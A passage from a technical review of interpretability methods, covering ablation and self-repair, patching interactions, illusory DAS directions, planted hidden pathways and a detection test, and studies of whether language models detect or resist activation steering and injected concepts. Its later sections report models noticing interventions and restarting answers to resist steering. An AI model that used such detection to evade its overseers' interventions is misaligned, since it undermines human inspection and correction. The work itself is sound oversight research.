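It is tempting to imagine that backups detect a failure and switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating parts were already active, pushing against the component before anyone removed it. When the component's signal weakens, so does the opposition. They placed every ablation on one scale. Take a neuron with activation a(x) on a true statement and a(x′) on a matching false one, and let m be the midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

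λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 is the original state, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the state for the false statement. If the neuron's activation is 4 for true and 2 for false, then m = 3 and Δ = −2. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −3, which is three times as far from neutral as the state for the false statement. Zero ablation would therefore insert a strong signal for "false", even if an observer thought it had removed the signal.

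Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later neurons and directions contributed to the model's verdict at different doses. Between −1 and 1, the contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative γ means that the direction works against the original signal. Of the 81 directions that could be tested in four models, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead have produced a flat response followed by a rise.

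This is good evidence for standing opposition, but it covers only one kind of true-or-false question, read at a single token, and the chosen directions have weights that favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that release is only part of the explanation. It ablates ten heads in the larger GPT-2 XL and attributes 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair to a response by later components, which it counts separately from release.

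Ablating an attention layer of the paused model may barely change the share of forks that end on B because later layers compensate. To check for this, the observer can log the later layers' direct effects in both altered and unaltered forks. The log has to include the first altered token, because the texts may diverge after it.

### Interaction effects

A component's effect can also depend on the state of everything around it, even if no later layer compensates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this dependence is part of an ordinary patching estimate. An observer can patch in two directions. Noising runs the model on the clean input and inserts the component's activation from a corrupted input. Denoising runs the corrupted input and inserts the clean activation. The effects of the two differ by an interaction term:

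noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

A component can appear essential under noising but useless under denoising, or the reverse. Suppose the output is 1 only if the component and the rest of the network both carry the right signal. Noising the component reduces the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Denoising it has no effect because the rest of the network still lacks the signal, so the interaction is 1. Now suppose either signal is enough. Noising has no effect because the rest of the network still has the signal, while denoising raises the output from 0 to 1, so the interaction is −1.

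Real heads can come close to these extremes. One of the name movers in GPT-2 small had a denoising effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, so its noising effect was only 0.294. It ranked first among all heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Neither ranking is complete. Denoising missed most of the heads that detect repeated names, because those heads matter only when other heads are working too.

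Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C

Here δ_M is the change in the component between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and C is the greatest curvature of the output over the states involved. If the output were linear in both changes, C and the interaction would both be zero. When the researchers gradually moved six heads from their clean to their corrupted activations, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

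Results are therefore more consistent when the two prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar test whose two prompts differed by one word. The correlation was 0.509 for IOI with new names throughout the corrupted prompt, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

Groups of components also interact. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit lowered the model's preference for the correct name by about 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise this preference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is ablated, which adding up the effects of single heads would not have predicted.

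In the running example, the observer can patch in both directions between a run heading for B and one heading for C, and the difference between the two effects gives the interaction. Choosing runs with similar text keeps the interaction small, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. For example, four induction heads help detect the repetition in IOI prompts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, both versions still contained the repetition, and noising no longer ranked any of these heads among the top 26.

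## Testing whether an intervention used the model's own mechanism

Suppose an observer patches the paused model and its forks switch from option B to option C. The model may normally use the patched direction to choose its answer, but a hidden pathway can produce the same switch. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows in advance which patches work through the model's own mechanism, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how to find out.

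### A patch that works through a dormant direction

A one-direction patch copies a single number, the activation's projection onto a unit vector v, from the source run to the original run. The patch works only if this number differs between the runs and changing the activation along v affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. Along the first, called causally disconnected, the activation differs between the runs, but the difference has no effect on the rest of the network. Along the second, called dormant, the activation is the same in both runs, but changing it would affect the output.

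A toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Here h₃ carries the signal, h₁ is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is dormant. If the original input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. If the observer instead patches along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the output also changes to 5. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch adds half of this difference to both h₁ and h₂, which turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1) and gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch changes the output through h₂, which is zero on every ordinary input.

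When an observer patches an MLP's hidden activations along a direction v, the effect may depend on a disconnected part of v, which the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. To test for this, the observer removes that part and patches along the remainder. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on the disconnected part.

Makelov and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer, each encoding which of the two names comes first. Earlier research had found this MLP unimportant for the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A value above 100% means that the wrong name overtook the correct one on average.

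| What the patch replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Later layers read every direction in the residual stream in some way, so calling part of it "disconnected" means only that the three name mover heads do not read that part.

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the correct name. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction that worked, with an even larger effect. They therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components communicating through the residual stream. They recommend searching for subspaces in the residual stream and checking more than the final output. *Decomposing Representation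 Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) followed this advice and also chose subspaces that depend little on one another.

### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that ordinary activations also vary along disconnected directions, which later layers ignore. A direction that the network uses can therefore have a disconnected part, and removing that part can weaken a valid patch.

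They illustrate this with the toy network's h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is the right one. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 80% less than the original effect, so the test wrongly rejects h₃.

This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length, whereas a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but patching with the rescaled vector gives an output of 5, so there is no loss. The misleading direction also passes the test after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. The general objection still holds, and a drop in effect is not enough to show that a patch is misleading.

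Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP patch flipped the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time, so they consider this a null result. Cutting the lead by about 50% can mean that a probability moved only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift still matters, because circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three such shifts together would flip the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this training may have produced a direction that only returns the source's answer.

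Wu and colleagues got similar numbers when they repeated the first experiment. Intervening in the residual stream flipped 70% of predictions, compared with 4% in the MLP. So the disagreement is mainly about interpretation. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true mechanism. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the names' order and cancel out, though they think this is unlikely for every MLP layer between communicating components. Their strongest evidence is the result with random weights, in which DAS found a working direction in an untrained MLP that cannot have learned a mechanism for the task.

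### Planting pathways whose effects are known

In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) worked around the missing definition by adding hidden pathways to trained models. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, ranging from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters.

In the agreement task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the gender task, it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Each intervention changes the residual stream at one token and succeeds if the model gives the answer that fits the source prompt.

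A planted unit reads the input x̃ of a later MLP along a direction u and computes

a = ReLU(u · x̃ − b)

The threshold b is slightly above the largest value of u · x̃ on any benchmark prompt. For example, if that value is 4.0 and b is 4.5, the unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt but outputs 1 when an intervention pushes u · x̃ to 5.5. Liu and Chen set the strength so that exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation changes the gap between the two answers' logits by about 3. Each configuration has 24 units, half reading directions along which natural activations vary a lot and half reading directions along which they barely vary.

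There are four kinds of pathway:

- Silent pathways add new units that write directly to the output.
- Hijacking pathways drive one of the model's existing neurons.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and clip each one to its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

The first three kinds are "unit-visible", because at least one unit leaves its natural range when the pathway is active.

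Running each intervention again with the planted pathways switched off gives it an exact label. Suppose the logit gap favours the intended answer by 2 with the pathways on. If it favours the other answer by 0.5 with them off, the intervention is a wrong-mechanism success, because the intended answer depended on the planted pathways. If it still favours the intended answer by 0.5, the intervention succeeds without the pathways, but it counts as pathway-dominated because they supplied 1.5 of the 2 logits, more than half.

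### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Their test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), does not use these labels. It has four steps:

1. Run ordinary prompts and group them by the model's answer. For each MLP neuron after the altered layer, record the range from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile of its activations in each group.
2. Run the intervention, and note the model's answer and the gap LD between the two answers' logits.
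3. Repeat the intervention, but clamp each later neuron to its range for that answer. A value above the range becomes the top of the range, and a value below it becomes the bottom. Work layer by layer, so that later neurons respond to the clamped values.
4. Measure how much of the gap disappeared and divide by the typical gap on ordinary prompts.

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD_natural|

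If an intervention favours "she" by 3 logits and clamping reduces this to 0.5, out-of-range activity supplied 2.5 logits. If the model's margin on a typical prompt is also 2.5 logits, the HPC is 1. When an unnatural activation differs from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore, nothing needs clamping and the HPC is zero.

In the first patched case of the previous section's worked circuit, clamping u₃ to zero, its only natural value, removes the whole score, so the test flags the patch. In the second case, the patched activation is unnatural, but the three units take the same values as in one of the natural class A cases. Clamping therefore changes nothing, and the test passes the patch.

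### How well the tests found the planted pathways

Liu and Chen compared HPC with simpler measures, including two distances at the altered site. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the altered activation is from the closest natural one. Local-PCA distance measures how far it is from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations.

The table shows each measure's AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the wrong-mechanism successes tend to score lower. Each entry is the range over the four models.

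| Measure | Gender, unit-visible | Agreement, unit-visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.44 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.43 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Unnaturalness of later MLP layers | 0.57–0.90 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.35–0.48 | 0.56–0.91 |
| HPC | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
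| HPC after projection | 0.82–0.93 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, both distances did worse than guessing for every model, with values between 0.21 and 0.46. The wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. An observer who kept only the patches closest to natural activations could therefore keep a higher share of misleading ones.

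Measuring distance at the site also produces false alarms. In a small artificial network, a threshold that caught 90% of the pathway-dependent interventions also flagged 93 to 100% of harmless ones, depending on the distance used. HPC flagged none of the harmless ones. A test by Grant and colleagues, which adds the unnatural part of an altered activation to natural activations and checks whether the output changes, flagged 4% of them. In the language models, however, that test's AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

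HPC's scores of 0.82 to 1.00 on unit-visible pathways are weak evidence that the method works. For a silent pathway, clamping each planted unit to its natural range sets it to zero, which is almost the same operation that produced the label. Liu and Chen treat these scores as a sanity check. The in-range pathways are the real test, and HPC scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on them in the three larger models.

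The version in the last row first replaces each later layer's activation with the closest point on a surface through the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer. This can detect some unnatural combinations. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 on the two Pythia models and 0.85 on Qwen's agreement task, but only 0.57 on GPT-2's gender task and 0.48 on Qwen's gender task. No measure in the study did reliably better than chance on in-range pathways in Qwen's gender task.

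### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

DAS searches for any direction that produces the intended output, so it may find a planted pathway before it finds the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained pathways. The table shows the share of DAS's successes that were pathway-dominated, and the range of that share across the three unit-visible kinds of pathway.

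| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, 81 to 100% of the successes relied mainly on planted pathways. The shares were lower on the agreement task, where the models' own signal is strong. Liu and Chen designed half of the planted units to be helpful shortcuts where possible, so these figures show how DAS behaves when an easy shortcut exists, not how often trained models contain one. Every intervention in the benchmark altered the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommended, so that precaution alone does not prevent reliance on planted pathways.

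DAS can also use a pathway that was absent during its training. When directions learned on the unmodified models were applied at up to four times normal strength after unit-visible pathways were added, 31 to 77% of the successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated. Increasing the strength of a patch until it works carries the same risk.

To block the main directions that carry the genuine signal, the researchers ran a harsher test, restricted DAS, which excluded the 32 directions along which the site's activations vary most and the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. On GPT-2's gender task, restricted DAS still succeeded in 12 to 26% of cases with unit-visible pathways, and all of these successes were pathway-dominated.

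One experiment, run only on GPT-2, added a penalty to the DAS training goal that grows as later MLP activations move away from natural activations for the intended answer. On the gender task, the share of successes that were pathway-dominated fell from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the genuine directions were blocked, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92–100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. The penalty therefore works when DAS can use the model's own mechanism, but a researcher who has excluded that mechanism by mistake could still get a convincing false result.

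### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen ran HPC on ordinary models, without planting anything, to see whether interventions in them rely on hidden pathways. They flagged a successful intervention if its HPC exceeded 1. For full patching, mean-difference patching and two forms of DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any combination of model and task, and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen. With one or four of the main directions blocked, about 30% of its successes on the agreement task were flagged (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as were 12 to 14% on the gender task. All of these cases came from interventions at the final token. They involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range, not normally silent ones. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes were flagged with one direction blocked. Those successes probably used genuine information that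 extended beyond the blocked directions.

The Qwen cases are only candidates, because researchers can't check them by switching off a natural pathway they haven't identified. Self-repair may also distort the measurement because later layers can respond to the clamping.

Interpreting the low rates for standard interventions requires a positive control, which measures how often the same threshold catches known cases. In models with planted pathways, the threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. It would probably miss nearly all in-range cases in an unmodified model too. The low rates are therefore good evidence against strong reliance on out-of-range MLP neurons, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations.

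HPC would also miss pathways through attention or at other token positions, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the final token. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only every second MLP layer. A weaker natural pathway could tip a close decision and still fall below the threshold, because it supplies less than a full typical margin.

### Variation across hardware

The results also depend on the hardware. Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU with the same code and random seed. Wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853. Among successes, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76 for HPC and from 0.72 to 0.51 for the test by Grant and colleagues.

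They attribute the change to differences in the DAS training and in the matrix calculations that supply the directions. Small numerical differences can lead DAS to another direction, which may use the planted pathway less. HPC was more stable at picking out pathway-dominated interventions from all interventions, successful or not, with an AUROC of 1.00 on both GPUs. An observer should therefore train a learned patch several times before concluding anything about its mechanism, because one seed on one machine yields only one of the possible directions.

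### Applying the test to a forced answer

HPC requires a single decision with a measurable margin, so in the running example it suits a forced answer better than a free continuation. The observer collects ordinary runs in which the model answers C when forced, records the neurons' ranges at the position where it answers, and repeats the patched run with those ranges imposed. This takes well over 1,000 ordinary runs, because with fewer, the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles that define the ranges are little more than the smallest and largest values seen.

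If the observer patches the paused token and the request comes after it, the change passes through the positions in between, so the observer may need to clamp neurons at those positions too. Planting a silent unit and an in-range pathway in the same model would show what this version of the test can detect.

### Comparing a learned patch with the whole state

A patch can also mislead without any unusual activity in later layers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes directions that link two unrelated properties. One part of the direction distinguishes the inputs, and the other steers the output. Unlike a dormant direction, the steering part is active on ordinary inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such links with DAS in an agreement task and in two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

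Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first encodes the subject's gender, −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and later layers ignore it. The second controls the verb, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The sentence about a man has the activation (−2, −1), and the one about a woman has (2, −1). Patching from the "woman" activation into the "man" activation along the direction (1, 1)/√2 adds (2, 2) and gives (0, 1), so the model writes a plural verb. An observer could wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number. HPC would not detect this error, because later layers compute the same thing they compute for a plural subject.

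Patching the whole activation exposes the mistake in this example, because it replaces (−2, −1) with (2, −1) and the verb stays singular. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose this comparison as a general check, since copying the whole state involves no training and transfers only what the network computed there. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part separately approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

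In published results, intervening on a single direction often has a larger effect than intervening on the whole state. In one benchmark, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for the whole state. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole stream. The size of such an effect overstates what the network does at that point, though the excess does not prove that the direction is irrelevant.

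Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training goal. DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the effect grows. In tests on the last state before the output in fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input brought it close to that effect. An observer who learns a direction for switching the paused model from B to C can likewise train the direction to match the margin of a run that reached C without intervention.

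## Whether the model notices the intervention

Even a patch that works through the model's own mechanism can have a second, unintended effect. Suppose an observer adds a direction for option C to the paused model's residual stream, and the altered forks write "wait" more often than the unaltered ones, recheck the calculation and return to B. The direction may have pushed the model towards C, and the model may then have rechecked because its state no longer fitted the text. In that case, the endings would reflect both the direction's content and the model's response to the intervention, and the observer could be wrong to conclude from them that the direction has little influence on the answer.

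Self-repair happens silently within a forward pass, but a reaction to the intervention itself can last for many tokens and change what the model writes. Such a reaction requires the network to carry some information that its state is unusual and to use that information in later computation.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. In a new prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question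 to the end of the reply.

Another model graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. The order matters because a steered model tends to write about the concept anyway and could infer the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheaters, and then corrected itself.

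Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. This figure is probably slightly too high, because Lindsey picked the best of many settings. The model never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, but its false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to answer yes by injecting them during unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The share of yes answers did not rise. To test whether the model was claiming detections as an excuse to write about the concept, Lindsey also used a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had much less effect. The model reported nothing until they were as long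 as a concept vector at strength 8, compared with 2 in the main test, and then reported something in only 9 of 100 trials.

Researchers usually inspect a model without warning it about injections. When Lindsey asked a model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but the model showed any sign of recognising the injected concept in only 2 of 50 replies.

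Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to forced answers. He placed an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. Altering activations can therefore affect whether a model accepts words the observer wrote for it as its own.

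### Detecting a change and naming it

Naming the injected concept is less surprising than detecting the injection, because adding a "bread" vector in a late layer makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Detection requires the model to compare its state with the rest of the context. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the two abilities rely on largely separate parts of Gemma3-27B, a model with public weights. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to changes in many directions and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. Naming depends mostly on other, later layers.

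Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection without reliably naming the injected concept. The models' wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple", and came earlier in the reply than correct guesses.

Some concepts are much easier to detect than others, and a single direction that pushes the model towards "yes" explains only part of the difference. Macar, Yang and colleagues took the average difference between easy and hard concepts and gave each easy concept a hard concept's value along that direction. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept each easy concept's original value along that direction and swapped everything else, detection fell to 44.4%. For 23.3% of pairs of easy concepts, the model also detected both the vector from one concept to the other and its exact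 opposite, which a single "yes" direction could not produce.

Detection also depends on training. Before any assistant training, Gemma's answers reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one. OLMo-3.1-32B's developers published a version from each training stage, and its answers first distinguished the two kinds of trial after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

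Training can also keep a model from reporting a change it detects. Removing the direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised its detection rate at one intervention strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false reports also rose, from 0 to 7.3%. An ordinary model's denial that it noticed a change is therefore weak evidence that the change had no effect on it.

### Training a model to detect steering

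Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report steering, and first worked out how detectable a vector should be. Suppose natural activations vary normally around their expected value with covariance matrix Σ. If someone adds a vector v at strength α, the best possible detector has a signal-to-noise ratio of

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

For example, a shift of 2 along a direction where activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a ratio of 4 and is easy to detect. If the standard deviation is 4, the same shift gives a ratio of 0.5 and looks like ordinary variation. By this reasoning, a patch that stays close to the natural distribution should also be harder for the model to detect, although the experiments covered only steering vectors.

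The seven models trained on 500 concepts. Some training examples contained random noise or no injection, so that the models would learn when to answer no. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the models reported an injection on clean inputs.

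In Gemma 2 9B, the trained detector responded mainly to vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as its training vectors. Among vectors made by other methods, it detected 64 to 96% of those with a cosine similarity to the training vectors of about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. It detected only 6% of random vectors of equal size.

Detection training did not make the models more resistant to steering. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers on 150 factual questions, all five followed the steering more often after the training than before. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma 2 9B and from 21.2% to 34.8% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

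Two other changes complicate this comparison. Strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, which counted as failed steering, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fine-tuning also lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, and raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with, without any steering, from 1% to 23%. The experiment shows that detecting the steering didn't protect the models from it. Testing whether detection itself makes a model easier to steer would require comparing these models with others given the same amount of fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

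### The objection: a general sensitivity to irregularity

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The first, privileged access, requires that a report depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Concept injection meets this condition because the input text is the same with and without the injected vector. The second requires the model to represent something about its own representations, for instance that one of them has changed. Accurate reports cannot establish this, because a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds a threshold could be very accurate without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

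If every trial is either normal or injected, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so the model's score is not enough to tell which one its reports track. In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but nobody alters its activations.

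Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B passed the original test, but they often reported an injected thought in gaslight trials too. This is weak evidence by itself because neither of the two permitted answers described a manipulated prompt. When the researchers added a third answer for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance and chose "activations" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely passed the two-way test but also failed the three-way one.

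These results suggest that irregularity in general triggers the reports. A model could also fail the three-way test because it prefers one answer, as Qwen seems to have done. Passing would not prove introspection either, because a model could learn to recognise the typical signature of a steering vector. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack the ability. Lindsey had already suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, so the dispute is partly about whether to call that introspection.

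Singh and colleagues found a more basic flaw in another kind of test, in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. Classifiers that read only the word embeddings did at least as well as the models, so the task did not require access to internal states.

If an intervention makes a model's state irregular and the model starts rechecking its work in response, the intervention has changed its behaviour, whether or not the model can identify the cause. An observer therefore doesn't need to settle whether the model can introspect.

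### Asking where the change was

A further weakness of yes-or-no questions is that the intervention may make the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. Lindsey found no such shift in Claude, but Hahami and colleagues (2025) found one in their own experiments. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoid the problem by asking where the change was. Their prompt contains ten labelled words, and they inject a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model has to give the position's label or answer "none". Only the first token of the answer counts, so the model cannot draw on anything it has already written.

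| Model | Right position, with injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. The figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in calibration. Results also varied with the labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

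Two controls are relevant to the objection. Accuracy was below chance with random vectors of equal size, so the size of the change does not explain the result. Accuracy was also low when the concept word was written into the text without an injection, which suggests that the models do not report every change in content as an alteration. But a new word in a list of ten is probably much less irregular than a prompt that announces an obsession, so this second control does not overturn the gaslight result.

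Zou and colleagues also traced the answer to two kinds of attention heads. Groups of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers patched in gate heads from an injection at one position and router heads from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position associated with the router heads. This shows how the report arises but does not settle the dispute, because Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, while Singh and colleagues ask for evidence of a separate monitoring process.

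A linear probe may also be enough to locate a change. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences in the first layer of OLMo 3 32B, using vectors four times as long as a typical activation. Early in the model's training, a linear probe at the last token identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe was correct 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even before the model had been trained at all, the same kind of probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels.

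The architecture alone passes a trace of the change on to later tokens, and a probe can often detect that trace in altered forks even if the model does not use it.

The study also shows that random vectors can be easy to notice. Half of its trials used random directions, so the finished model must have located at least 79% of them to reach 89.6% overall. The result may differ from that of Zou and colleagues because the intervention was larger, since Rubin and colleagues altered every word of a sentence and Zou and colleagues altered a single token. Accuracy also depended on the layer. At the same relative strength, it fell to 37.7% when the injection was at layer 6.

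### Self-correction under steering

A model can also react to an intervention without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant answer.

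Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved their answers in less than 1%. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered responses.

The restarts could come from an internal signal or from the model reading its own off-topic text. To find out, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues copied the beginnings of steered responses into runs without steering. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of these runs, compared with 2 to 3% of matched runs where the steering continued. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. The text alone can therefore cause a restart, and active steering makes one less likely.

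It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, because the steering continues. Under the same steering, responses scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after a relevant passage from an unsteered run, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. A relevant passage therefore accounts for about half of the improvement seen after self-correction. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may help more than a generic passage, or that correcting activates other mechanisms.

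Selection may explain some of the rest. Under the definition used, an episode counts only if the last attempt scores higher than the first. The corrections in this comparison had therefore already succeeded once, while the other two groups were new samples. An observer could remove this advantage by resampling the continuation from the point where the model restarts.

Some evidence suggests that internal features contribute to self-correction. Setting 26 features associated with off-topic text to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features of similar activity did not reduce self-correction. But some of the 26 features respond more to on-topic text than to off-topic text.

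### Checks for a reaction to the intervention

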